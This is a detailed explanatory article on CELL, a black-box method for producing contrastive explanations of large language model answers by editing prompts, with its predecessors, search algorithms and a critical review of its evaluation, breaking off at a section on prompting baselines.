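# CELL: contrastive explanations for large language models, by Ronny Luss, Erik Miehling and Amit Dhurandhar

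## From explaining a classifier to explaining a generated answer

CELL is a method for explaining why a large language model gave a certain answer to a prompt. It makes small edits to the prompt, sends the edited versions to the model, and stops when one of them produces an answer that differs from the original in a respect the user has chosen. The edited prompt and its answer together form the explanation. Ronny Luss, Erik Miehling and Amit Dhurandhar introduced the method at IBM Research in *CELL your Model* (2024). Dhurandhar was also the first author of the 2018 method from which CELL descends.

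*ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), the paper on IBM's open-source explanation toolkit, gives a short example. A user asks a model for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles, and the model answers "Airline". CELL replaces the word "way" with "price", and the model now answers "$1,099". A second model, which labels pairs of texts as agreeing, contradicting or neutral, changes its label from neutral to contradiction, which ends the search after ten calls to the model. The explanation is roughly that the model answered "Airline" because the prompt asked for a way to travel, and would have answered with a sum of money if the prompt had asked for a price.

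### Contrast and attribution

A contrastive explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. People often explain things this way. For example, someone might describe Steve as the tall one with long hair and no glasses, where "no glasses" distinguishes him from Bob, who is also tall with long hair but wears glasses.

The more common approach to explaining language models is attribution, which scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. A recent example is MExGen, by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), including Luss and Dhurandhar. It removes or replaces pieces of the input, measures how much the generated text changes each time, and turns the measurements into scores. Of the six other toolkits and methods that Wei and colleagues compare with their own, only one offers contrastive explanations.

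For the New York question, attribution might give "way" a high score. The user would learn that the word was important but would still have to guess which replacement leads to which answer. A contrastive explanation supplies one such replacement and the answer it produces, but it gives no information about the remaining words, several of which might also have changed the answer if edited.

### The Contrastive Explanations Method

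*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) for classifiers, models that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. CEM explains a classification using two ideas from medicine and criminology: pertinent positives, whose presence is minimally sufficient for the classification, and pertinent negatives, whose absence is necessary for it. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but a doctor will most likely diagnose flu if there is no sputum and there are no chills. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, and sputum and chills are pertinent negatives. In images of handwritten digits, the pertinent positives and negatives are pixels. In one of the 2018 tests, the network classified a digit as a 3 because of the strokes it had and because it lacked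 a short horizontal line at the top. When that line was added, the network classified it as a 5.

To find a pertinent negative, CEM searches for the smallest addition that changes the class. Write x₀ for the input, t₀ for its class and δ for whatever CEM adds. The method looks for the δ that minimises

c · f(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

Here f is the class-change loss, which equals the classifier's score for t₀ minus its highest score for any other class, with a floor at −κ. Once another class's score exceeds t₀'s by κ, the loss stops falling, so the search gains nothing by moving the input further into the new class.

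Two sparsity penalties keep the addition small. The sum of absolute values, ‖δ‖₁, drives most entries of δ to exactly zero, so few features change, and the sum of squares, ‖δ‖₂², limits the size of the remaining changes. The last term penalizes unrealistic images. It uses an autoencoder, AE, which is a network trained to compress an example and then rebuild it. Because AE rebuilds ordinary digits well and strange ones badly, a large gap between x₀ + δ and its reconstruction indicates an implausible image. The weights c, β and γ balance the terms, and γ is zero when no good autoencoder is available.

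The objective for pertinent positives has the same form. Here δ consists of parts of the original input, and the loss is low when the classifier still assigns those parts alone to class t₀.

CEM solves both problems with gradients. The solver, a variant of the FISTA algorithm, moves δ a step down the gradient of the smooth terms, shrinks every entry towards zero by β (entries within β of zero become zero), and clips the result to the allowed range. It does this 1,000 times for each of nine values of c, raising c tenfold whenever a run has failed to change the class. CEM keeps the successful perturbation with the smallest penalty. Dhurandhar and colleagues call the classifiers black boxes in the sense that the networks are opaque. The solver still needs the class scores and a way to differentiate them, which somebody who can only type prompts into a chatbot doesn't have.

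The procedure is closely related to adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that make a classifier go wrong. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that attacks add and delete features at the same time, while a pertinent negative may only add them.

They tested the explanations with domain experts, using procurement data from a large corporation. Its staff had labelled millions of invoices from one year as low, medium or high risk, and a three-layer network predicted these labels with 91.6% accuracy. The researchers drew 15 invoices from each risk class and asked the experts whether the explanations suited the classifications. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor but was for a risky commodity. CEM's pertinent negative was the vendor's presence on a list of forbidden parties, and the expert agreed that the company would have blocked the invoice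 if the vendor had been on that list.

Over the 45 invoices, the experts accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. (Neither figure is a whole number of invoices out of 45, so these are presumably averages over several experts.) Two attribution methods, LIME and LRP, reached 86.6% and 88.2% when their positively scored features were treated as pertinent positives. The contrastive method's lead over LRP is about one invoice, which is too little to rank the methods. The pertinent negatives couldn't be compared with anything, because neither LIME nor LRP produces an equivalent. The experts judged whether an explanation was sensible, and an explanation can be sensible even when the network relied on something else.

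Dhurandhar and colleagues also fed the pertinent negatives back into their classifiers for digits, invoices and brain scans, and the class changed every time. This result was almost guaranteed, because the solver keeps only perturbations that change the class.

### From pixels to words

CEM does not carry over directly to text, because a word cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, and an odd word is much more noticeable than an odd pixel. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021; published at EMNLP 2022), which Luss and Dhurandhar co-authored, therefore searches over word edits. Its method, CAT, ranks the words of a sentence by an attribution score, masks the important ones and uses the language model BERT to propose replacements or insertions. If one edit is not enough, CAT repeats the process on the best candidates.

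CAT's objective keeps most of the structure of CEM's. One term measures the change of class, another counts the word edits, and a third measures how realistic the sentence is by its likelihood under a language model. CAT adds classifiers for 42 attributes, which are topics such as medicine or politics. An edit scores well if it changes at least one topic score a lot while leaving most of the others about the same, and CAT reports the changed topics next to the edited sentence. For the headline "New Human Species Discovered", which the model had classified as science and technology, CAT replaced "Discovered" with "influenza", and the class changed to world news. CAT sensibly listed medicine as an added topic, but it also listed cryptography as a removed one, which makes no sense, because the classifiers that produce the topic labels make mistakes.

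CAT changed the predicted class of all 500 test texts from each of four datasets. An earlier method, GYC, changed it for 42% of news headlines and needed nearly twice as many edits.

The two user studies tested whether people can work out from an explanation what the model did, a task the invoice experts had not faced. The 75 volunteers, who had backgrounds in data science, engineering and business analytics, used contrastive explanations to guess which of four classes the model had given a news article. Thirty-seven of them compared CAT with GYC, and 38 compared it with another method, MICE. In both studies they guessed more accurately with CAT, though MICE came much closer than GYC. They also rated CAT higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and understandability. Each participant saw only five or seven examples per method, all from one dataset. Nobody worked without an explanation,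 so the studies rank the methods but don't show how much any of them helped.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) did include that comparison, explaining why a language model predicts one next word rather than another. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution usually gives the top score to the word just before the predicted one, which explains little beyond the "-ing". Yin and Neubig instead score each input word by how much it raises the model's output for "barking" relative to an alternative. The gradient versions of their method take the gradient of the difference between the model's outputs for the two words, whereas ordinary attribution takes the gradient for "barking" alone. They find that "dog" is important when the alternative is "crying", and "stop" is important when the alternative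 is "walking".

Ten graduate students in machine learning then guessed which of two words GPT-2 had chosen, making 4,000 judgements in all. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% and 63.1% with two kinds of ordinary attribution, and 65.6% and 64.6% with their contrastive versions. The contrast therefore improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, a statistically significant but small gain.

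Yin and Neubig use the word "contrastive" differently from the IBM group. They score the words of the input without changing it. In their terms, CEM, CAT and CELL give counterfactual explanations, because these methods modify the input until the output changes. Yin and Neubig warned that counterfactual methods may become intractable when inputs are long and there are many possible alternatives.

### Answers that have no class

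All these methods depend on a fixed list of outputs. CEM and CAT look for edits to the input that change the predicted class. Yin and Neubig explain one predicted word at a time by comparing it with a named alternative from the vocabulary. A generated answer of three sentences doesn't belong to a class, and nearly any edit to the prompt will change its wording. The new wording may still mean the same thing, as with "Take a plane" and "You should fly". A search that stopped at the first different output would therefore stop almost immediately, without explaining the answer.

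Luss and colleagues let the user decide what counts as different. They describe their key insight as being that a contrastive explanation needs only a scoring function that is meaningful to the user, not a class label. The function scores a new answer against the original, and an answer whose score passes a threshold counts as a contrast. The score might measure contradiction, preference or dissimilarity between the two answers. The search that maximises it needs no gradients. Wei and colleagues place CELL in their most restrictive access category, where the explainer sees only the model's output text.

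This creates a problem that classifiers do not have. A classifier answers the same question for every input, but editing a prompt can change the question. Replacing "way" with "price" changed it to one whose answer should be a sum of money. The two answers do contrast, but a reader could have predicted that from the prompts without knowing anything about the model.

### The versions of the paper

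*CELL your Model* exists in three versions, dated 17 June 2024, 16 October 2024 and 17 February 2025. The subtitle changed early on from "Contrastive Explanation Methods for Large Language Models" to "Contrastive Explanations for Large Language Models". Luss and colleagues also renamed their two algorithms, which causes more confusion. One is a simple step-by-step search, and the other is a search with a limit on the number of model calls. In 2024 they were called "CELL" and "CELL-budget", but in the last version they are called "m-CELL" and "CELL". A result for "CELL" in any work based on the 2024 text is therefore a result for what is now m-CELL.

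The February 2025 version also drops a priority claim. In the 2024 abstracts, Luss and colleagues described their methods as, to the best of their knowledge, "the first contrastive explanation methods requiring simply black-box/query access". Yin and Neubig had already published contrastive explanations for language models, but theirs need gradients or the model's numerical scores for words. The novelty was only in doing without these.

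CELL does not seem to have a peer-reviewed version. ML Anthology's page *Luss, Ronny* lists four publications at machine-learning venues for 2024 and 2025, and CELL is not among them. In November 2025, Wei and colleagues, including Luss, still cited the preprint, although they cited conference papers for the other two methods in the toolkit.

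## How CELL searches for a prompt edit

### The optimisation problem

CELL looks for the smallest edit to a prompt that changes the answer enough to count as a contrast. *CELL your Model* writes this as an optimisation problem:

minimise f(x₀, x)

subject to g(x₀, x, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ and x ∈ 𝒳

Here x₀ is the original prompt, x is an edited prompt, and 𝒳 is the set of all prompts under consideration. LLM(x₀) and LLM(x) are the model's answers to the two prompts. The scoring function g measures how much the new answer differs from the original in the respect that matters to the user, and δ is the score at which the difference counts as a contrast.

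The function f works as a distance, though Luss and colleagues call it a measure of similarity. It counts how many times the method has masked a piece of x₀ and filled the gap with new words. They chose this count over text-similarity measures to limit calls to the model.

The notation LLM(x) implies that each prompt has one answer. Chatbots usually generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A contrast might come from this randomness rather than from the edit, unless the user turns the randomness off.

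CEM, the 2018 method for classifiers, solved a problem of much the same form, and most of its parts have a replacement in CELL.

| Purpose | CEM | CELL |
|---|---|---|
| Defining a contrast | The predicted class changes | The user's score reaches δ |
| Keeping the change small | Penalties on the size of the change | A count of masked and refilled pieces |
| Keeping the input realistic | An autoencoder | An infiller |
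| Guiding the search | Gradients and class scores | Prompts and the text of the answers |
| Finding what is sufficient for the output | Pertinent positives | Nothing |

The infiller is a smaller language model that writes text to fit a gap. Infillers based on BERT put exactly one word in each gap, while BART and T5 can put in several, so the prompt can grow or shrink. Luss and colleagues used T5-large in their experiments. The infiller receives no information about the score, so it proposes words that are likely in that place, whether or not they are likely to change the answer. Unlike its predecessor CAT, CELL does not measure how natural the finished prompt is.

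CELL doesn't find pertinent positives, so it cannot tell a user which part of a prompt would be enough on its own to produce the same answer. Its edited prompts aren't quite pertinent negatives either, because infilling removes words as well as adding them. In this respect CELL is closer to an adversarial attack, and Luss and colleagues say the problem they formulate generalises both contrastive explanations and attacks.

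### Three ways to score a contrast

The **preference** score uses SteamSHP, a model trained to predict how helpful a response is to a prompt. CELL gives it the original prompt and the two answers, turns its outputs into probabilities and subtracts one from the other. The sign of the difference shows which answer SteamSHP rates as more helpful, so a user can search specifically for a worse or better answer.

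According to Wei and colleagues, the scorer rates the new answer as a reply to the original prompt. An edit that merely changes the question, such as replacing "way" with "price" in the New York example, will therefore tend to produce an answer that the scorer rates as worse.

The **contradiction** metric uses an NLI model to estimate the probability p₂ that the new answer contradicts the original one, and the probability p₁ that the original answer contradicts itself, which should be close to zero. The score is p₂ − p₁. Because it is calculated from the answers alone, it cannot distinguish a model that contradicts itself from one that correctly answers two different questions.

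**BLEU_SUMM.** Luss and colleagues designed this score for summaries. BLEU measures the overlap in wording between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. If a is the BLEU score between the two prompts and b the BLEU score between the two answers, then

BLEU_SUMM = 0.2a + 0.8(1 − b)

The score is high when a small edit to the prompt produces a very different answer. An unedited prompt with an unchanged answer scores 0.2, so δ has to be higher than that. BLEU compares words, not meanings, so a mere paraphrase can count as a large change.

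IBM's toolkit adds a scorer, used in the New York example, that checks whether the original prompt still entails the new answer. Its "contradiction" label is hard to interpret there because the original prompt is a question and asserts nothing that an answer could contradict. For conversations, Luss and colleagues instead have another language model, Mixtral, grade the answer several times against a written criterion such as helpfulness, and they average the grades.

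### When the scorer is also a black box

The argument for CELL is that a contrast needs only a score that is meaningful to the user. A user can check a BLEU score by counting words, but can't check a SteamSHP helpfulness score this way, because SteamSHP is itself a language model, and how it scores answers is as hidden as how the model under study produces them.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, raise this problem for reward models, which score answers during chatbot training. They point out that a single reward has no clear meaning outside a comparison between two answers. CELL avoids this problem because its preference score is always a comparison. To find out why a reward model prefers one answer to another, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite both answers along 15 attributes, such as clarity and harmlessness,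 each time trying to overturn the model's preference. They then checked which rewrites succeeded.

Some results were odd. In one case, the prompt was about betting on dog fights, and the reward model rightly gave a higher reward to an answer that avoided the question. Yet its reward for that answer rose when GPT-4o made the wording disrespectful to the user or added incorrect information. Jiang and colleagues found that two larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters each, similarly favored disrespectful answers.

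They did not test SteamSHP, which may have different quirks or fewer of them. If it has any, CELL is likely to run into them, because it tries many edits and keeps the ones with the highest scores. The user sees both answers and can disagree with the score, which limits the damage unless they run CELL on hundreds of prompts and read only the scores.

Jiang and colleagues also use the rewrites that failed to change the preference, and treat the attributes involved as less relevant to it. CELL's budgeted search stores its failed edits with their scores, but returns only the best prompt. Showing the failed edits too would require no extra calls and would give the user some idea of which words made little difference, which was part of the purpose of pertinent positives.

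### m-CELL, the step-by-step search

Both of CELL's algorithms start by splitting the prompt into n pieces of split_k consecutive words. In the toolkit's output for the New York question, "way to" becomes "price to", which is consistent with a split into pairs of words. Pairs would divide the 13-word question into seven pieces, the last a single word.

m-CELL then masks and refills each piece in turn, leaving the rest of the prompt alone. It sends all n edited prompts to the model and scores the answers. If the highest score reaches δ, m-CELL returns that prompt and its answer. Otherwise it keeps the highest-scoring edit, and repeats the procedure on the n − 1 pieces that it has not yet changed. It stops when an edit reaches δ or when no pieces remain.

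In the worst case, m-CELL tries n edits in the first round, n − 1 in the second, and so on down to 1. The total is

n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2

For 12 pieces this comes to 78 calls, plus one for the original answer. (Taken literally, the pseudocode asks for the current prompt's answer again at the start of every round, which would make 90 calls in all, but a program can store those answers.)

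In the limitations section of the first version of *CELL your Model*, Luss and colleagues give a much higher figure, writing that the search can query the model n! times. For 12 pieces, n! is about 479 million, the number of orders in which one could edit all 12. A search that tried every order might need about that many queries. But m-CELL keeps one edit per round and never goes back, so the queries in each round add up instead of multiplying. The n! figure therefore contradicts the pseudocode in the same paper.

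m-CELL saves computation by skipping nearly all the possible edits. A prompt split into 12 pieces has 4,095 different sets of pieces that could be edited, even before counting alternative replacement words, and m-CELL tries at most 78 of them.

The optimisation problem compares each new answer with the original answer. More seriously, the pseudocode for m-CELL departs from this from the second round onwards, comparing each new answer with the answer to the current, already edited prompt. Suppose the original answer recommends flying, and the best edit in the first round makes the model weakly recommend the train, which scores just below δ. In the second round, an edit that brings the model back to flying may contradict the train answer strongly enough to reach δ. m-CELL would then return, as a contrast, an answer that agrees with the original. It could also miss a contrast if the answer drifts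 far from the original in small steps, none of which reaches δ. Scoring every candidate against the original answer would fix both problems without extra calls to the model. The pseudocode for the budgeted search in the first version already does this.

### The search with a query budget

m-CELL becomes too expensive for long prompts. A document of 1,000 words, cut into pairs, has 500 pieces, so the first round alone takes 500 calls and the worst case takes 125,250. Luss and colleagues therefore regard the second algorithm, which stops after at most B calls, as their main algorithmic contribution.

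CELL's search builds on one that Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) developed in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* to find how far from an example its explanation still holds. Their method draws a box around the example and looks inside it for a point where the explanation fits the model badly. If it finds one, it tries a smaller box. Otherwise, it tries a larger one. To find bad points with few queries, it picks some points at random and tests a few neighbours of each. It then keeps the half of the points with the worst neighbours and tests more neighbours of those.

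CELL searches prompts in a similar way, but it looks for high scores instead of bad fits. Each outer iteration begins with a set of edited prompts, called seeds. CELL creates a share α of them by replacing one more piece of a previously edited prompt, and the rest by replacing one piece of the original prompt. With a higher α, the search works more on existing edits and explores fewer new ones. In the first iteration there are no earlier edits, so every seed comes from the original.

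The search then runs for several rounds. In each round, it replaces one more piece of each seed to make new prompts, then scores them. It stops if the best score so far has reached δ. Otherwise, it halves the number of seeds, uses the best-scoring prompts from that round as the new seeds, and makes more new edits to each.

The exact numbers depend on q, which is B/log B rounded down. Iteration t uses 2^(t+1) seeds if (t + 1)·2^t is at most q, and 2^t seeds otherwise. An iteration that starts with s seeds has log s rounds, rounded up. A round with m seeds makes q/(m × number of rounds) new edits per seed, rounded down.

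For B = 100, the budget in the paper's worked examples, natural logarithms give q = 21. The first two iterations then look like this, provided the prompt has enough pieces and no edit reaches δ:

| Iteration | Round | Seeds | New edits per seed | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The call count includes the seeds because the sampling function in the pseudocode returns them along with the new prompts, and the search scores everything the function returns. Without the seeds, the first iteration would take 8 + 10 = 18 calls, not 24. Scoring the seeds also matters for the quality of the explanation. A first-iteration seed differs from the original prompt in one piece, and the new prompts made from it differ in two, so a search that skipped the seeds could not return a one-piece edit in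 that iteration.

*CELL your Model* does not give the base of the logarithm. Dhurandhar and colleagues use base 2 in the trust-region paper, which would make q 15. The first iteration would then make one new edit around each of four seeds, then three new edits around each of two seeds.

The toolkit's New York example, which had a budget of 50 and stopped after ten calls in the first iteration, does not settle the matter. With natural logarithms, the pseudocode would check the threshold after 8 calls and again after 16, so the released code probably differs from the pseudocode in some detail.

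The trust-region search has a mathematical guarantee. The probability that it misses the worst point by more than a chosen margin falls exponentially with the number of queries, as long as the sampling has some chance of landing close enough to that point. Luss and colleagues give no such guarantee for text, where the condition may well fail. If the infiller never generates the word that would change the answer, more queries won't help.

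It is also unclear how much the halving helps on short prompts. In the trust-region experiments, plain random sampling was good enough for inputs with up to about 100 dimensions, and the adaptive search did best at around 10,000. A prompt of a dozen pieces is small by comparison, although each piece has many possible replacements. Editing pieces at random with the same budget would test this, but Luss and colleagues instead compare the budgeted search with m-CELL and a prompting baseline.

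### What the search can miss

Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the smallest edit, which is the goal of the optimisation problem. Neither calculates f, and the size of an edit affects the search only through the order in which the algorithms try edits.

m-CELL does try every single-piece edit before any two-piece edit, so if one of its single replacements is enough, it will return a one-piece edit. Beyond that the greedy choice can mislead it. Suppose the answer changes only when pieces A and B both change, but editing piece C gives the highest score in the first round. m-CELL keeps the edit to C, and any prompt it returns will include it, whether or not it contributes anything.

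The budgeted search does even less to limit the number of edits. Its second round can already produce prompts with three edited pieces. When it stops, it returns the prompt with the highest score, even if another has fewer edits. With δ at 0.5, for example, it would return a three-piece edit that scored 0.9 over a one-piece edit that scored 0.6.

If CELL returns a prompt with three changes, the user knows that the model answered differently with all three in place, but not whether all three were necessary. One remedy would be to restore the original words one piece at a time after the search and check whether the contrast remains. A single pass would take one call per edited piece.

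When split_k is 3, replacing three consecutive words counts as one edit. A larger split_k therefore shortens the search but makes the explanation coarser.

In the first version, Luss and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with long prompts. When a model answers a question from a long document, the answer often depends on one short passage, and a search that picks pieces at random may never reach it. Each call tests at most one new replacement, so a search limited to 100 calls can reach at most 100 pieces of a 500-piece document. If a single piece decides the answer, the search will miss it at least four times out of five. It may still return a contrast by changing the question or another part of the prompt, and the user could not tell from the output that the decisive passage was never tested.

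Other methods from the same group narrow down the text first, as CAT does with attribution scores. MExGen, the attribution method in IBM's toolkit, scores whole sentences and then divides only some of them into smaller parts. It can work from the text of the answers alone, so CELL could use it to choose where to edit without more access to the model. The scoring would use some of the budget, though.

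## What the measurements show

### The test design

In the February 2025 version of *CELL your Model*, Luss and colleagues tested the method on 500 short prompts and 500 long ones. The short prompts were questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a dataset for studying how chatbots handle ethical matters. The long prompts were documents from XSum, a collection of news articles for testing summarisers. The models they sought to explain included the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

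The June 2024 version of *CELL your Model* used 500 prompts from the same corpus but only 250 XSum documents. The models were Llama 2, at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and BART, a small summariser. These older results are still useful because they show how the two searches differ in computation, success rate and size of edit.

Both versions of the paper compare CELL with a prompting baseline, but the baselines differ. In the 2024 version, Luss and colleagues asked the model being explained for a less preferable answer to the original prompt. This left the prompt unchanged, so it could serve as a benchmark for how much worse an answer can get, but it didn't explain the original answer. In the 2025 version, Llama 3.1 8B had to write the contrastive prompt itself, which makes the baseline a real alternative to CELL. The model had one attempt per prompt.

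### CELL against direct prompting

A language model judged prompts and answers from CELL and the baseline. Luss and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The judge favored CELL's prompts in 50.6% to 60.6% of cases and the baseline's in 36.4% to 47.6%. The gap was much larger for the answers, with CELL's contradicting the original answer in 75.2% to 85.0% of cases and the baseline's in 11.8% to 15.0%.

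All these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 500, so we can roughly estimate how much chance could matter. If CELL's lowest share for prompts and the baseline's highest come from the same temperature, the judge preferred 253 of CELL's prompts and 238 of the baseline's, a difference chance could easily produce. At the other extreme, the split would be 303 to 182, which is far too wide for chance. So the judge probably did prefer CELL's prompts, but the advantage is modest and depends on the temperature.

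The gap in contradictions is too large to be a sampling accident. It does have another possible cause, which is that CELL tries many edits and keeps the best, while the baseline tries one. In the 2024 tests, the budgeted search made between 18 and 31 calls on average when it was looking for a contradiction. Suppose a single prompted edit succeeds 13% of the time, roughly the baseline's rate. The chance that at least one of 18 independent attempts succeeds is then

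1 − 0.87¹⁸ ≈ 0.92

which is higher than CELL's best figure. Attempts on the same prompt are not really independent, since some questions are hard to turn around however often one tries, and the true figure would be lower. But the calculation shows that repetition alone might account for most of the gap. A fairer baseline would let the language model write as many candidates as CELL may try, and use CELL's own scorer to choose among them.

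### Grading with the scorer that guided the search

The judge was a separate model from the one that scored CELL's candidates, although both checked for contradictions. For the preference results, the same helpfulness model, SteamSHP, was used for both the search and the evaluation. CELL searches for an answer that SteamSHP scores well below the original, and the tables then report the size of that drop, so a successful search necessarily does well on this test.

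In the paper's June 2024 version, when CELL searched with the preference score, SteamSHP scored the original answer higher than CELL's by 0.32 to 0.35 on average, with a standard error of 0.01. It scored the baseline's deliberately worse answer higher than CELL's by 0.16 to 0.26, with a standard error of 0.02. A gap of 0.34 means that SteamSHP gave the original answer a probability of about 0.67 of being the more helpful one, and CELL's answer 0.33.

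The small standard errors show that the averages would hardly change with another 500 prompts from the same corpus, but not whether the gap measures anything interesting. SteamSHP scores CELL's answer as a reply to the original question rather than the changed one, which puts that answer at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of the explanation. The 2024 baseline had no such disadvantage because it answered the original question, though badly. The tables would be easier to interpret if they also gave the average score of arbitrary edits made without a search.

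One set of results comes closer to an independent test. Luss and colleagues also ran the search with the contradiction score, and the results are labeled as preference scores in the table's caption. If the caption is right, the search and the grading used different scorers. The gaps shrank to 0.21 to 0.25 against the original answers and 0.10 to 0.17 against the baseline's. CELL's answers still rated lower than answers the model had been told to make worse, although the objection about the changed question applies here too.

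The preference gap over the baseline also grows with split_k. For the budgeted search on Llama 2 13B, the gap rose from 0.16 when CELL replaced one word at a time to 0.25 when it replaced three. Luss and colleagues describe this as slightly better quality. But the edits also nearly doubled in size, and larger edits are more likely to change the subject.

### How often the search succeeds, and how large the edits are

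The flip rate is harder to inflate than the preference gap because it counts the prompts where CELL fails. In the February 2025 tests, CELL found an answer that passed the threshold for 88% to 95% of prompts with the preference score, but for only 58% to 79% with the contradiction score. The lower rate for contradiction is unsurprising, since a contradiction has to address the same matter as the original answer and say the opposite, while any answer that wanders off the point is less helpful.

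A user who asks for a contradiction will not get one for between a fifth and two-fifths of prompts. In the 2024 pseudocode, the budgeted search returns its best prompt even when it runs out of calls, and it gives no warning, so the user has to check the score. This may also explain why the judge found contradictions in up to 85.0% of cases when no flip rate for contradiction exceeded 79%. The judge probably accepted some answers that the NLI model had scored below the threshold.

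The table compares the 2024 results of the two searches on Llama 2 13B. Each cell gives the figure for m-CELL first, then the one for the budgeted search.

| Score | split_k | Calls | Seconds | Flip rate | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 1 | 25.3 / 13.5 | 130.9 / 74.1 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.12 / 0.15 |
| Preference | 2 | 13.2 / 13.5 | 64.8 / 70.7 | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.16 / 0.21 |
| Preference | 3 | 9.2 / 12.7 | 72.4 / 65.9 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.23 / 0.28 |
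| Contradiction | 1 | 38.9 / 28.1 | 175.4 / 143.4 | 0.74 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.17 |
| Contradiction | 2 | 20.0 / 22.1 | 104.5 / 130.3 | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.23 / 0.23 |
| Contradiction | 3 | 13.7 / 18.4 | 99.6 / 81.2 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.31 / 0.31 |

m-CELL succeeds more often when the pieces are single words, and the budgeted search when they are longer. The likely reason is that m-CELL runs out of pieces. A 15-word prompt cut into threes has only five, so m-CELL can try at most 15 edits before it gives up. The budgeted search can return to the original prompt and ask the infiller for different words in the same place. With single words the same prompt offers m-CELL up to 120 edits, and its thoroughness pays off.

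With the preference score, m-CELL also makes smaller edits at every setting, as expected from its search order. On a 15-word prompt, an edit distance of 0.12 is just under two words and 0.28 is about four. With the contradiction score, the two searches make edits of almost the same size. At split_k = 3, both change nearly a third of the prompt, which is a lot for an explanation meant to describe a small change.

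Luss and colleagues compare these figures with earlier work on classifiers, where flip rates are typically 0.95 or higher. They attribute CELL's lower rates to the difficulty of explaining generated text, and point out that many of the earlier methods could use gradients to find the important words. To measure how much of the original content the edited prompts preserve, they turned both versions into vectors with BERT and calculated the cosine similarity, which was at least 0.99 for every model and score. They attribute this high similarity to better infillers. However, a measure that stays at 0.99 while a third of the words change can't be very sensitive, and replacing one important word may alter the question completely without changing the similarity.

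### What a search costs

CELL's budgeted search is meant to reduce the number of calls, but on short prompts the reduction depends on split_k, the number of words in each piece. In explaining Llama 2 13B with the preference score, CELL averaged 13.5 calls with single-word pieces, while m-CELL averaged 25.3. With three-word pieces, m-CELL used fewer calls, 9.2 against CELL's 12.7. m-CELL has to finish a whole round before it can stop, and a round takes longer when there are more pieces.

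At split_k = 3, m-CELL was faster than the budgeted search for the 70-billion-parameter model, taking 53.6 seconds on average against 72.8. For the 13-billion-parameter model it was slower, at 72.4 seconds against 65.9, and the difference was larger with the contradiction score. Luss and colleagues write that m-CELL is faster at this setting because it makes fewer calls, but the times in their table support this only for the 70-billion-parameter model. With either model, a user with the same hardware (one A100 graphics processor) would wait about a minute or more for an explanation of a one-sentence question.

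The averages may also make the budgeted search look more efficient than it is. With the preference score and single words, 12% of its searches failed. If each failed search had used a full budget of 100 calls, as in the worked examples, the failures would have added 12 calls to the average. That would leave fewer than two calls for each successful search, which is impossible because the search checks the threshold only after scoring a batch of prompts. Either the averages leave out the failed searches, or those searches stopped well before 100 calls.

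A budget should help most with long documents. In the 2024 tests with BART, longer documents took more calls and more time. Using smaller pieces usually took more calls, but not always on the longest documents. Luss and colleagues suggest that replacing many consecutive words in those documents may disturb the context too much to produce a good contrast.

In the 2025 tests, the number of calls levelled off as the XSum documents became longer. This keeps costs down for users who pay per call, but it is weak evidence that the search works on long texts, because a limit on calls will produce a plateau whether or not the searches succeed. Flip rates would show whether they succeed, but Luss and colleagues report them only for the Moral Integrity Corpus.

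They also stopped m-CELL after two minutes. Some limit was necessary, but this one was short for the method. In 2024 tests on other models, m-CELL with single words averaged 130.9 seconds for preference and 175.4 for contradiction. Cutting off the longest searches can understate both how much computation m-CELL needs and how often it succeeds, since some of those searches might have found a contrast.

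### No test with people

Luss and colleagues did not test CELL's explanations on people. In their earlier work, procurement experts assessed CEM's explanations of invoices, and volunteers used CAT's explanations to guess a classifier's output. CELL needs a test with people at least as much, because only users can confirm that its scores are meaningful to them.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues, from the same research group, did evaluate MExGen, the attribution method in IBM's toolkit, with people as well as automatically. According to *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, the participants were 88 machine-learning practitioners from a large technology company. Each saw news articles with machine-written summaries, and explanations that coloured the parts of each article by their importance to the summary. In seven comparisons, the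 participants said which of two explanations better showed how the model had produced the summary, and which one they preferred.

The participants' opinions agreed with the automated measurements overall, with one exception. MExGen can measure changes in a summary either with the model's own probabilities or by comparing the texts with BERT. The participants thought the BERT version explained the model better, which the automated evaluation had not found. Luss and colleagues have no comparable check on whether SteamSHP or the NLI model picks out contrasts that users would recognise.

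A study of this kind would still not show whether the explanations are faithful. As the MExGen researchers acknowledge, they measured how faithful people thought the explanations were, and people can be wrong about that. It would be more informative to show participants a few of CELL's contrastive prompts and answers, then ask them to predict how the model will answer a new variation of the prompt. Some participants should get no explanation, so that the study can measure whether CELL helps.

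### How good could a prompting baseline be?

The prompting baseline matters because it is much simpler than CELL, requiring no infiller or search. Users can check its results just as easily, by sending the new prompt to the model and reading the answer. If a language model could write good contrastive prompts on request, CELL's search would have little advantage beyond smaller edits. Two groups of researchers have measured how well models write such prompts for their own answers.

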